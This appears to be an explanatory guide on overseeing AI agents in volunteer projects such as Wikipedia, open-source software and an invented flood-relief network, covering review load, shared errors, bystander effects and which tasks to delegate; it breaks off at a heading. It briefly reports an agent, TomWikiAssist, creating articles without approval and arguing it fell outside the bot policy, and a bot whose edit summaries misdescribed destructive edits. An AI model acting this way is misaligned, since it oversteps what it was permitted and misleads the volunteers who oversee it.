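# Overseeing AI Agents That Work Alongside Human Volunteers

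## Volunteer projects and the AI agents working in them

A volunteer project is a shared effort in which unpaid people do most of the work. Wikipedia is the best-known example, and similar projects produce much of the software that runs the internet. Volunteers also classify astronomers' images, check claims on social media and carry supplies to people after floods. Automated programs have long helped with some of this work, and they have edited Wikipedia since 2002. More recently, AI systems have become able to do longer tasks by themselves, such as writing an article, fixing a bug in a program or working through a large number of requests for help. Some projects have chosen to use these systems, and outsiders have also used them on projects without asking. In both cases, much of the checking falls to volunteers, whose time is limited.

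### Agents, bots and the people around them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step human direction. A system that reads a bug report, runs the program to reproduce the fault, edits the code and submits the result is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about the bug is not.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) did not choose one and instead set four tests. A product had to work with little human oversight and pursue a broadly stated goal through at least three tool calls of its own, which are steps in which the model operates another program. It also needed write access to a computer, so that it could change things outside the conversation, and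 had to cope with vague instructions and new tasks. The survey left out products that only write code. That exclusion suits a survey of general-purpose products but would make little sense for a volunteer project, because an agent that only writes code can fill a reviewer's queue as fast as any other.

A bot is any software that makes changes or takes other actions automatically. Older bots follow fixed rules or use a narrow classifier, which is a program that sorts items into a few categories, such as "vandalism" and "not vandalism". An AI agent is a more flexible kind of bot, and this flexibility makes it harder to spot. Wikipedia's older bots drew concern mostly because of their speed and volume, but an agent can edit at the pace of a person, as editors pointed out in a debate covered in The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

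The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can change or stop it. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the operator stays responsible for whatever the bot account contributes. The operator is usually not the company that trained the underlying model, and may be someone nobody in the project has met.

A volunteer works for the project without pay and can stop at any time. A coordinator is a person with the authority to assign work, set rules or remove participants, and is often a volunteer too. In open-source software, whose code anyone may read, reuse and alter, a coordinator who decides which changes enter the project is called a maintainer.

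### How volunteer projects coordinate people

Encyclopedias and open-source software projects use a public queue with review, in which anyone may contribute, contributors pick their own tasks, and someone more experienced checks the result. In software, the contributor submits a proposed change, called a pull request. A maintainer reads it, may ask for alterations, and then either accepts it into the code or closes it. On Wikipedia, most edits appear immediately and reviewers check them afterwards, with volunteer patrollers going over every new article. When reviewers fall behind, good contributors to a software project have to wait, while bad text on Wikipedia stays in public view.

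Citizen science projects, in which members of the public help with research, often have many people judge the same item. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sorted galaxies by shape from telescope images. According to Bit by Bit's *Galaxy Zoo*, part of a textbook on social research, about 40 people classified each galaxy, and the researchers combined their answers to make up for the volunteers' lack of training. Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking program on the social network X, works on a related principle. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes how volunteers write short, sourced corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. X displays a correction only if enough raters with different political perspectives find it helpful.

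Pooling answers in this way limits the effect of a careless individual, since one wrong answer in 40 changes little. But it takes a lot of volunteers' attention. At Galaxy Zoo's rate, another 1,000 galaxies would require 40,000 more judgements.

Disaster relief depends on a coordinator to assign volunteers. A family stranded on a roof cannot wait for a volunteer to choose to help them, and if two crews choose the same roof, another family gets no help. The coordinator therefore has to know who is free, where they are and what they can do, and then send them. Volunteers usually have to work with other organisations too. Team Rubicon's *Disaster response* describes how the American volunteer organisation joins a response already run by government agencies or voluntary groups when that helps, and takes the lead if nobody else responds.

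Agents have only begun to enter this kind of work. Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) lists 40 possible uses of AI, named in meetings with dozens of emergency managers, officials, researchers and nonprofit leaders. The uses included matching needs with resources and tracking personnel and volunteers, but participants were by far most interested in situational awareness, or working out what is happening and where. Most of these uses were still hopes. Actual use was patchy, and some staff worked through personal chatbot accounts because their agencies had given no clear guidance. Salesforce's *AI* article on disaster management gives a more concrete case. Good360, a charity that passes surplus goods to people in need, has a two-person disaster team, which used an agent during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 to summarise donated products and search the charity's network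 of nonprofits. Salesforce sells the platform behind that agent, so its account is closer to a customer story than to an evaluation.

### Why volunteers cannot be managed like employees

An employer with a backlog can hire people, pay for overtime or assign someone to the dull tasks, but a coordinator of volunteers can only ask for help. Volunteers choose their tasks, partly by what interests them. They may work for an evening and then be away for a month, and they can leave without notice if the work becomes unpleasant. A small number of people also tend to do a large share of the work, so losing a few regulars may hurt more than losing many occasional helpers.

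Some projects write this freedom into their rules. Zooniverse, a large citizen-science platform, launched its *AI Ethics Framework* in 2026, after volunteers asked for more openness about AI. About a third of the platform's active projects use machine learning. The framework requires research teams to make clear which of their workflows use it, and volunteers who dislike it can pick something else or decline to take part. Teams also have to watch how automation affects the remaining work. If machines take all the easy items, newcomers may find nothing they can do unless the team trains them first.

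The best figures on why volunteers leave come from open-source software. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports a survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers for their work. Respondents could give more than one reason. Among those who had quit or considered quitting, 54% said other things in their life and work took priority, 51% had lost interest, 44% were experiencing burnout and 38% did not earn enough from the work to make it worthwhile. *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes*, a commentary on a burnout report by Miranda Heath, adds that 60% of maintainers work unpaid and that 60% have quit or considered quitting. Its 44% figure for burnout is probably the same survey result, in which case it applies only to maintainers who had quit or considered quitting.

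None of this establishes that agents drive volunteers away. People leave mostly because their circumstances change or the work stops interesting them, and both happened long before agents existed. But the figures suggest that many reviewers may already be thinking about leaving. If so, it would not take many evenings of reading machine-written submissions to make some of them quit.

This matters because a project's review capacity, the amount of work its people can check properly in a given time, is limited. For a long time, the effort of contributing kept submissions roughly within that limit. GitHub, the site where a large share of open-source projects keep their code and receive changes, calls this friction a "natural, if imperfect filter" in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026). Someone who spent a weekend on a pull request at least cared about it. An agent removes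 most of the effort of submitting a change, but reviewing it takes as much work as before. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) reports that in many cases review time has risen faster than the number of maintainers. It compares the effect on reviewers to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a server with traffic until it stops responding. GitHub sells AI coding tools itself, so it is unlikely to exaggerate complaints about them.

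The shortage can make itself worse. Suppose a project receives 50 submissions a day and its volunteers can check 40, so the backlog grows by 10 a day. After a few weeks, the backlog discourages one or two regular volunteers, and capacity drops to 35. The backlog then grows by 15 a day, even though submissions haven't increased. A paid team can have the same initial shortfall, but its manager has money to fix it. In a volunteer project, a rule that a person must check everything an agent produces depends on time that volunteers have not committed to giving.

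### What an agent does, and who sent it

How much attention an agent takes up depends first on its role in the project. Some agents propose work that has no effect until people accept it. The AI writers on Community Notes, for example, find eligible posts on X and draft corrections for volunteers to rate. Other agents sort work by labeling it, ranking it or passing it to someone, and leave the decision to others. On Zooniverse, for instance, machines remove blank images before volunteers see the rest. A third kind of agent acts directly, making changes that take effect without anyone's acceptance. Wikipedia's approved anti-vandalism bots, the forerunners of such agents, have long worked this way, and in March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist created new articles there without approval.

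A poor proposal wastes some of a reviewer's time, while a wrong action may need to be undone, perhaps after people have relied on it. Sorting is often harmless, but if an agent wrongly puts a case at the bottom of a long pile, a person may never read it, and then nobody can notice the mistake.

One system can fill more than one role. *How we built a software factory*, a post by Phillips on the blog of the internet company Cloudflare, describes a set of agents that handle bug reports for Astro, an open-source tool for building websites. One agent tries to reproduce the reported fault, another looks for the cause, a third checks whether the behaviour was intended, and a fourth writes a repair. The developers separated the steps because a single model tended to force through a fix even where no bug existed. These steps are mostly sorting and diagnosis, but the system then acts directly, in a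 small way, by posting its findings and a trial version of the software for the person who reported the bug. If that person confirms that the repair works, the system opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the repair to the project's code. Phillips reports that open bug reports and other issues fell from over 200 to about 30, but these figures come from the system's own developers, and a count of open issues is weak evidence of how good the repairs were. By the same account, the agents repeatedly fixed one family of bugs in a way that broke something else, until the developers added an explanatory comment to the code.

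Where the agent comes from also matters. Astro's agents belong to the project, so its developers can read their logs, change their instructions and switch them off. A project may not be able to do any of this with an outside agent. Willison (2026), a software developer, reports that in February 2026 an account that appeared to be an autonomous agent sent a pull request to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, recognised the request as AI-generated and closed it. Maintainers may not always be able to tell, since Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they surveyed do not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they are AI.

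Some cases fall in between. The AI writers on Community Notes belong to outside developers, but X requires those developers to enrol first. A trusted volunteer may also use an AI tool privately. Zooniverse tells its volunteers not to use ChatGPT or similar tools for classifying unless they have explicit permission, because the researchers want human judgement. In such cases, the project should check whether someone with authority in it agreed to the agent and knows who can stop it. If not, the project should treat the agent as an outsider's, even if it knows the person behind it well.

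### An invented example: the flood-relief network

The running example is an invented flood-relief network with 300 volunteers and several agents. It receives 2,000 requests for help a day, of which 100 are life-threatening, such as a call from a man on a roof in rising water or a woman whose oxygen supply will run out by evening. The other 1,900 are for things like food, blankets, a lift to a shelter or help pumping out a cellar. Volunteers drive, crew boats, carry supplies and answer phones. Coordinators, who are also volunteers, decide who goes where.

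The network deployed three agents of its own. One sorts incoming requests by urgency, another proposes which team should take each request, and a third sends routine messages, such as confirmations that a request has arrived, without waiting for a person to approve each one. Outsiders' agents can also submit requests through the network's public web form. For example, a well-meaning resident could set up an agent to collect pleas from social media and enter them there.

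When the *React AI* team at MIT's Urban Risk Lab interviewed local emergency managers, they learned that assessing a report and starting a response took 10 minutes on average. The group has built an image classifier to shorten this time by tagging photographs from the public for signs such as flooding and severe damage. At 10 minutes each, 2,000 requests a day would take about 333 hours. The 100 life-threatening ones would take less than 17 of those hours, if anyone knew in advance which they were. Shared equally among 300 volunteers, the work comes to 67 minutes per person per day, not counting the rescues themselves, and new volunteers might well be slower than the professionals interviewed. If 60 volunteers stay at home the next day, each remaining volunteer's share rises to 83 minutes.

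## How failures differ from those of an all-human group

The flood-relief network would make mistakes even without agents. Volunteers would misread addresses late at night, two crews would drive to the same house, and some requests would wait because nobody was on shift. Agents can reduce errors like these, but they also fail in ways that groups of people rarely do, so a coordinator used to working with people may not know what to look for.

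### Shared errors

Projects often ask several people to check the same thing, because each misses different faults. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of faults, independently of one another. The chance that all three miss a particular fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

A shared error is a mistake that several participants make together because they rely on the same model, data or instructions. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time. Now suppose half of each checker's misses are shared errors, so that all three miss the same 5% of faults. Chance overlaps among their other misses add only about 0.01 percentage points. The group then misses about 50 times as many faults as it would with independent misses, although each checker still misses only 10%.

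Adding checkers with the same blind spot doesn't solve this. A fourth independent checker would cut the combined miss rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, but if all four shared a blind spot, the rate would stay at about 5%. If the flood-relief network used three checks to pick out its 100 life-threatening requests a day, independent checks would together miss about one request every ten days, while checks that shared half their misses would miss about five a day.

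People share errors too. Volunteers who learned from the same faulty guide will repeat its mistakes, and they may all misread a blurred photograph. But they usually differ in experience and local knowledge, so someone who grew up near the river may recognise a street name that confuses everyone else. Three copies of one model with the same instructions differ much less.

Having different operators doesn't guarantee variety either. Several Wikipedia bots repair redirects, which are pages that forward readers to an article's current title. Geiger and Halfaker found that many of these bots run exactly the same code, even though different developers operate them (*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, 2017). This is convenient because it doesn't matter which bot makes a repair first, but a fault in the shared code could affect every bot that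 runs it.

Models from different companies may share fewer errors, but their agreement is still not proof. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) had two such models classify documents using written rules. The models agreed on 88% of 819 decisions, but the researchers warn that both could have made the same errors. Treude therefore read the sources to settle the disagreements, and also rechecked a random 15% of the 550 decisions on which the two models and an earlier AI-assisted attempt all agreed. Only one of the rechecked decisions needed changing, a good result for this task, although it depends on one person's judgement. Volunteer projects could also recheck a random sample of the decisions on which all checkers agree, because people tend to look only at disagreements and so miss errors that all the checkers share.

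The figure of one half is an assumption, but a project can measure its own by giving its three checkers 200 faults that people have already confirmed. If each checker misses 20 and the misses are independent, there will probably be no fault that all three miss. If all three miss the same ten, about half of each checker's misses are shared.

### Volume without effort

Agents can create far more reviewing work per hour of contributing than human volunteers do. Suppose a volunteer takes six hours to write a software change and a maintainer takes one hour to review it. If an agent's operator spends only five minutes on each change, six hours of the operator's time produce 72 changes, which take 72 hours to review.

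These numbers are invented, but Treude and Baltes quote a complaint about the same imbalance from the project behind Ghostty, an open-source program for typing commands to a computer. They also cite GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, but that total covers the whole site and is a poor guide to what any one volunteer project receives.

Treude and Baltes report that Faros AI, a company that sells software for analysing developers' work, used data from 22,000 developers to compare each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. Median time in review rose by 441.5%, to more than five times as long, and there was a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without any review. One explanation is that reviewers fell behind and began letting changes through unread. But other things may have changed between the two periods. Some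 developers also now review code in conversations with an agent, which the pull request doesn't record, so some of the changes that appear unreviewed may have been reviewed. Volunteers may also respond to a backlog differently from paid teams.

Maintainers complain about more than quantity. Treude and Baltes examined 50 documents about how software projects were responding to agents and found a lack of review capacity named in 35 of them. Nine of the 50 came from maintainers. All nine raised contribution norms, meaning what contributors and maintainers can expect of each other, and seven raised accountability, but none named volume and infrastructure as a problem. A maintainer may be willing to review a long queue if someone will answer questions about each change, but much less willing if operators abandon changes after receiving comments.

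Because agents can submit requests with little effort, the size of a queue also becomes harder to interpret. In an all-human group, a sudden rise usually means that more people want to contribute or, in a disaster, that more people need help. But if a resident's agent collects pleas from social media and enters 600 requests in the flood-relief network's form overnight, they might come from only 15 families, because 40 people had reposted each family's message. A person copying the posts by hand would probably have recognised the same photograph after a while. Assessing the requests at ten minutes each would take 100 hours, and a coordinator who took the jump as a sign of a worsening flood might also move crews away from people who needed them.

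### Diffusion of responsibility

People in a group may each do less because they know someone else could act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) demonstrated this by staging a medical emergency.

Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about problems at college. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later appeared to have one, asking for help before he choked and fell silent. The student could not hear what any other listener was doing. Darley and Latané varied how many listeners the student believed there were, and timed how long the student took to leave the room to report the seizure.

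| Listeners, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the seizure ended | Response time | Calculated chance that at least one listener reports by then |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*, where *P* is each listener's chance of helping and *n* is the number of listeners. By the end of the seizure, the victim was about as likely to get help from five listeners as from one, because the larger number of listeners made up for each one's lower chance of helping.

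The main difference was how quickly help came. After 45 seconds, a victim had about a 50% chance of having received help with one listener, and almost no chance with five. In the flood-relief network, a delay like this would hardly matter for a request for blankets, but it could kill someone whose oxygen was running out.

The students who stayed in their rooms were worried. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding what to do. Students who believed others were listening said this had not affected them, although the results suggest it had. If that is typical, a coordinator will learn little by asking volunteers whether an agent has made them slower to act. The study was small and used students from one university, but volunteers watching a shared queue from home are in a similar position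 because they often can't tell whether anyone else has responded.

Some evidence suggests that the bystander effect carries over to artificial partners. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes two online experiments by Le, Burke and Bayliss, with 123 and 102 participants. Each person had to stop a growing circle before they lost points, either alone or with an artificial partner called Bobby that could also stop it. People felt less in control of the outcome when Bobby could act, but when Bobby could only watch, they felt as much in control as when they were alone.

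An indirect measure changed in the opposite direction. People tend to perceive less time between an action and its result when they caused the action themselves, and this effect was stronger when Bobby could intervene. The experiments did not include a human partner for comparison, and people who feel less in control may still help.

In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), participants looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. The editorial *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction* reports that people working alone found more defects on average. Human partners can have a similar effect. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes earlier research in which people were more likely to reduce their effort when a partner performed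 well, while a poor partner could make them try harder. So a reliable agent may make its human checkers less careful than a bad one would. That is often a sensible use of their time, but the agent's rare mistakes get less attention as a result.

AI models may also show a form of bystander effect. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports one from 22,500 interactions with three models, which had to choose between working out their own answer and going along with a group. The models did not exchange messages with one another, so the experiment tested how they respond to the suggestion of a group, not how they behave in a working team. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) and earlier work it cites suggest that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent responsibility from spreading. In a volunteer project, giving that authority to a named person would usually be safer.

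Volunteers will therefore probably feel less responsible, and check less carefully, when an agent shares their work. They may also be slower to help in an emergency, but this is less certain because neither experiment with an artificial partner measured it. In the flood-relief network, the messaging agent's confirmations could make these problems worse. The woman waiting for oxygen may take a confirmation to mean that a crew is coming and not call again, as she probably would have without it. Volunteers who see it may assume that someone is handling her case.

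### Bots undoing each other's work

Automated participants can also work against each other without anyone noticing. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page, across 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the ten years, while each person reverted other people an average of 3 times.

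However, bots edit far more than people do, and a smaller share of their edits are reverts. Timing was a better sign that b

ots' conflicts differed from people's. Successive reverts between people typically came two minutes, a day or a year apart, while those between bots came about a month apart. Bots were also more likely to revert each other in turn, and some of these exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that the cause was a lack of formal coordination between bot owners.

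Geiger and Halfaker, both longtime Wikipedia editors, thought that most of these reverts were not disagreements. In one of their examples, a person renamed an article on relations between Japan and the United States, so a bot called Xqbot updated an old page that forwarded readers to it. Months later, another person changed the name back, and DarknessBot updated the same page again. In the records, DarknessBot had undone Xqbot's work, but both bots had done their job correctly and were running the same code.

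To find out how common this was, Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions, covering 2001 to 2016. The reverted bot did not respond in 93.9% of cases, and half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit. They classified the reverts using the bots' own descriptions of their edits and checked samples by hand. Most of the reverts repaired redirects or tidied links between languages. At most 4% were conflicts between bots, and the researchers' best estimate was about 0.5%. They also pointed out that Wikipedia did have a formal process, in which a group of volunteers had approved bots since 2004.

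Their reply is more convincing because they examined what the bots were doing, not just how often one undid another. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves believed the pattern they saw had ended after 2013, when Wikipedia moved its language links into a central database. Still, 0.5% is about 3,000 reverts, and some of these were real failures.

Mathbot, for example, updated lists of mathematical topics every day and wrote some links in a needlessly long form. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot then restored the long form. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012. The bots' developers had no real disagreement, and Mathbot's developer fixed the problem after someone mentioned it. Two people would be very unlikely to undo each other's work for that long without one of them complaining.

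A more damaging case happened in July 2016. Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies of web pages to references whose links no longer worked, but a bug made it delete parts of those references. AnomieBOT restored the deleted text, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times on one page in four days. Throughout, Cyberbot II described its edits as rescuing sources, so anyone who read only those descriptions would have seen nothing wrong.

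AI agents could make such conflicts harder to detect. Both groups of researchers found reverts by looking for pages that returned to an earlier version. An agent that rewrites a paragraph in new words each time may undo someone's work without restoring the old text, and a program that counts reverts would miss it.

### Bots that made a group faster

Adding bots does not always create new problems. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether very simple bots could help people coordinate. They recruited 4,000 people online for 230 sessions of a game. Each session had a network of 20 positions, and players had to choose among three colours so that no two neighbours matched. Players could see only their neighbours' colours. They had five minutes and earned more if the whole group finished sooner.

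Groups often got stuck. Two neighbours could still have the same colour even when every player had chosen the best one available, given their neighbours' choices. To get unstuck, someone had to make a choice that looked worse for a moment.

In some sessions, the researchers replaced three of the people with bots. The bots normally picked whichever colour was least common among their neighbours. Some did this every time, while others picked at random in 10% or 30% of their decisions, which the researchers called noise. The bots took either the three positions with the most neighbours, the three with the fewest, or three random ones. The researchers ran 20 sessions for each of the nine combinations of noise and position, and compared them with 30 all-human sessions.

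Only the groups whose bots had 10% noise and the best-connected positions clearly outperformed the all-human groups. Their median time was 103.1 seconds, 55.6% lower than the all-human groups' 232.4 seconds, and they solved 17 of 20 games (85%), compared with 20 of 30 (67%). Bots with no noise in the same positions tended to leave groups stuck for longer, and bots with 30% noise made the whole network less stable. The successful bots also changed how people played with one another, including those with no bot as a neighbour, and they helped most on networks with few possible solutions.

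In a further experiment with 340 people, the bots helped about as much when players knew which positions the bots held. However, players were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots were noisier.

The experiment is good evidence that bots can help a group, but the result may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. With nine comparisons, one may show a benefit by chance. A strict correction for this would raise the reported P-value from 0.015 to about 0.14, although an overall test had found differences among the conditions. The game also used only one type of network, with 20 participants who shared a goal and could reverse a bad choice in seconds. In a commentary on the experiment, the economist Gächter suggested testing other networks and incentives. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) later tested a different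 game, in which players chose whether to contribute to a common good. Bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%.

A flood-relief network should not copy the noise, because people might die if 10% of its crews went to random addresses. But the network can get stuck as the players did, with every crew serving its own area well and no boat free for a street between two areas. An agent could propose that one crew temporarily leave its area, and a coordinator who can see the whole map could decide whether the move is worth it.

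### Human failures that agents reduce

Agents do not get tired or bored, so they suit upkeep that people put off. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot removed 146,614 sets of obsolete links from English Wikipedia in 20 days, with the community's approval. A person taking ten seconds per set would have needed more than 400 hours. When a temporary lock on a page expires, typically after 7 or 30 days, other bots remove the lock notice, a task that a busy volunteer could easily forget.

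Agents can also work when no volunteer is available. An agent can sort a request that reaches the flood-relief network at 3 a.m. without waiting for the morning shift, and a sick volunteer can stay home without leaving the queue unattended. An agent's mistakes may also be easier to test for in advance because they don't depend on how long it has been working, whereas a person who sorts requests accurately at nine in the morning may do much worse after ten hours of work.

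The cover that AI agents provide can disappear all at once. If 60 of 300 volunteers stay home, the others can still do much of the work. But if the network's three agents all use the same AI company's service and it fails, sorting, routing and messaging stop together. By then, the volunteers who used to do that work may have moved on.

### Symptoms and first checks

The symptoms below can have more than one cause, so the first check is only a starting point.

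| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Several checks approve a case that turns out to be wrong | Shared error | Whether the checks use the same model, data or instructions |
| Submissions jump, but there is no sign of more contributors or more people in need | An agent is producing or copying submissions cheaply | How many came from each operator, and how many are duplicates |
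| The backlog shrinks although reviewers have no more time | People are approving work without reading it | How long reviewers spend on each case, and whether they now review it somewhere else |
| Many people have seen an urgent case and nobody has acted | Diffusion of responsibility | Whether the record names one person who must act |
| Volunteers find fewer faults after an agent starts checking first | They are making less effort, or fewer faults remain | What they find in a sample that the agent has not checked |
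| Two automated accounts keep changing the same item back | Conflicting instructions or a bug | The changes themselves, not the accounts' descriptions of them |
| One bot reverses many old changes by another, which does not respond | Routine upkeep after a rule or name changed | Whether the project approved the task |
| Every team is doing well locally, but some cases stay unserved | Sensible local choices are blocking a better arrangement | Whether moving one team would free another |
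| Several automated tasks stop or change on the same day | The agents depend on the same outside service | Which model and supplier each agent uses |

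## Choosing which tasks agents may take and which to keep for people

Agents suit some tasks in a volunteer project much better than others. In the flood-relief network, few volunteers would object if an agent told people that their requests had arrived, but many would object if it decided which of two families got the last available boat. A coordinator should consider each task separately, because a broad job such as "handling requests" includes both of these tasks.

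### Four questions about a task

1. Can someone undo the action?
2. Is checking the result quicker than doing the task?
3. Does the task need local or contextual knowledge?
4. Do people learn from the task, or stay involved because of it?

Anyone can revert a bad Wikipedia edit in seconds, but a message that gives a family's address to the wrong person can't be taken back. Some mistakes are reversible only if people notice them in time. A wrong entry in a list of closed roads is quick to correct, but a crew may already have driven into floodwater. The coordinator should therefore also ask how long a mistake would probably last before someone corrected it.

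Some tasks are much quicker to check than to do, but others take almost as long. A volunteer can see at a glance whether two requests have the same phone number. But to find out what a summary of a 40-page report left out, she has to read the report, which is most of the work of writing the summary herself.

Agents also have little local knowledge beyond what people have written down. A caller who reports being "behind the old mill" may mean a building that burned down 20 years ago, which local volunteers remember but no map shows. Sometimes the project can supply the missing information, as Astro's developers did when they explained a confusing piece of code in a comment. But a coordinator can't list every such fact in advance.

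People may need a task even when an agent could do it well. New volunteers in the flood-relief network might learn the district by phoning people back, and some might enjoy those calls more than anything else they do.

If nobody could undo an action, a person should normally decide whether to take it, although an agent can prepare the decision. If checking an agent's work takes as long as doing the task, delegating it saves little time. The table applies the questions to five of the network's tasks.

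| Task | Can someone undo it? | Quicker to check? | Needs local knowledge? | Do people learn from it? | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a request has arrived | Partly, with a second message | Yes | No | Very little | The agent sends wording that a coordinator has approved and that does not promise a crew |
| Joining duplicate requests | Yes, if the agent keeps the originals | Yes | Sometimes | A little | The agent joins them and a volunteer checks a sample |
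| Working out where "behind the old mill" is | Not once a crew has left | Only for someone who knows the area | Yes | Yes | The agent suggests places and a local volunteer chooses |
| Phoning people back about non-urgent requests | Usually | No | Yes | Yes | New volunteers make the calls |
| Choosing which family gets the last boat | No | No | Yes | Yes, for trainee coordinators | A coordinator decides |

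### Comparing the time

When people can repair an agent's mistakes, a coordinator can estimate whether delegating a task saves time. It does so when:

checking time + (rate of errors that survive checking × repair time) < time a person needs to do the task

Suppose a task takes a person 10 minutes. Checking an agent's version takes 3 minutes, and each mistake the checker misses takes 120 minutes to repair. If 1% of the checked results still contain a mistake, delegating takes an average of 3 + (0.01 × 120), or 4.2 minutes of people's time per task, which saves more than half the time. If 8% still contain a mistake, the average is 3 + (0.08 × 120), or 12.6 minutes, and the project should leave the task to people. The break-even rate is about 5.8%.

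If a slower, six-minute check cut the surviving errors from 8% to 2%, the expected time would fall to 8.4 minutes and delegation would save time again. The share of errors that survive can also rise after delegation starts, because people tend to check a reliable partner's work less carefully.

The sum leaves out the time spent redoing results that the checker rejects and the time spent repairing volunteers' mistakes. If the checker rejects 20% of the agent's results and does those tasks by hand, this adds two minutes per task on average, so the 4.2 minutes becomes 6.2. If 3% of volunteers' results contain a mistake that takes 120 minutes to repair, their average time per task is 13.6 minutes, not 10. The agent with 8% surviving errors would then take slightly less time than volunteers, so a project that counts only the agent's mistakes will keep too much work for people.

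To measure the surviving error rate, someone has to review results that have already passed the check. A small sample can mislead, because an agent exactly at the break-even rate would still show no mistakes in a sample of 50 about one time in 20.

Whose time an agent saves also matters. An agent that writes a software change saves the contributor's time but not the maintainer's, which is usually what the project lacks. In a draft policy on AI tools, LLVM, an open-source project that makes components for turning source code into runnable programs, called low-quality submissions that the sender has not reviewed "extractive" because they use the project's review and mentoring without matching effort from the contributor. Wikipedia's essay on large language models similarly describes an informal contract under which editors put enough work into their contributions that others don't have to clean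 up after them. A project with a long review queue should therefore count only reviewers' time when it works out how much time an agent would save.

### Tasks the sum cannot settle

If the flood-relief network gave an agent the first assessment of its 100 life-threatening requests a day, with the same three-minute check, volunteers would save 700 minutes a day before any repairs. But if 1% of the assessments were still wrong after the check, there would be about one serious mistake a day, such as sending no boat to a man on a roof. The formula would count that mistake as 120 minutes of repair work, even though the man could die and no repair work could undo that.

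Counting his death as a very large number of minutes wouldn't help much, because the result would depend almost entirely on the number chosen, and the volunteers would be trading their own time against the life of someone who had not agreed to it. Irreversible harms short of death raise the same problem. If an agent publishes the address of a woman hiding from a violent husband, the hours the network had saved until then do nothing for her.

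An average repair time can also hide a rare disaster. If 99 mistakes take 20 minutes each to repair and the hundredth takes 167 hours, the average is about two hours. A small project might survive any number of the short repairs but not the long one.

Agents may still have a role in life-and-death tasks, because people make fatal mistakes too, and a request that waits until morning for a careful human assessment may be answered too late. The coordinator should compare arrangements by estimating how many urgent requests each would miss or delay, and how long the delays would last. An agent that brings urgent cases to a person sooner may save lives even if it isn't accurate enough to close a case by itself.

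### Wikipedia's rule on changes that depend on context

Wikipedia restricted bots in a similar way long before AI agents. As of May 2024, its bot policy barred unsupervised bots from making context-sensitive changes that would normally need a person's attention, because an operator can rarely foresee every false positive. The policy's examples include correcting spelling and grammar, and converting words from one regional form of English to another.

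A bot that changes "color" to "colour" throughout an article on a British subject may also alter a quotation or the title of an American book. A person would usually avoid this mistake, and a modern agent would avoid it more often than an old rule-based bot. The case for keeping spelling changes for people may therefore be weaker than it was, but the operator would still have to show how often the agent gets them wrong.

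The policy allows exceptions with the community's agreement. An operator may be able to show that a task will produce no false positives, for instance by preparing a complete list of changes for a single run. The community can also let a task run unsupervised at a false positive rate it accepts, as in the policy's example of removing vandalism. That task does fairly well on the four questions. Anyone can restore an edit that a bot wrongly removed, much vandalism is obvious without special knowledge, and readers would see the vandalism until a person got to it.

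A community that accepts an error rate needs to know what the rate measures. Suppose a bot examines 95,000 good edits and 5,000 that are vandalism. If it removes 0.1% of the good edits and 40% of the vandalism, it makes 95 wrong removals and 2,000 correct ones. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, but about 4.5% of its removals are mistakes. Both figures are correct, and an operator who wants approval will probably quote the smaller one.

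The policy is stricter about people. Bots should not assign categories to articles about them. A person should check the list of articles that would be affected before a bot adds any sensitive category. A reader may believe and repeat a false label about someone's religion before an editor removes it.

Some operators may argue that these rules apply only to software simpler than their agents. *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) recounts that TomWikiAssist, the agent that created articles without approval, argued that an AI agent was more than a bot and so fell outside the bot policy. Editors blocked it, the first time they had blocked an account run by a self-declared AI agent. The argument was weak because the policy covers all automated editing, including tools that only assist a human editor. A project can avoid this dispute by writing rules that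 cover a task whatever software performs it.

### The English Wikipedia guideline of March 2026

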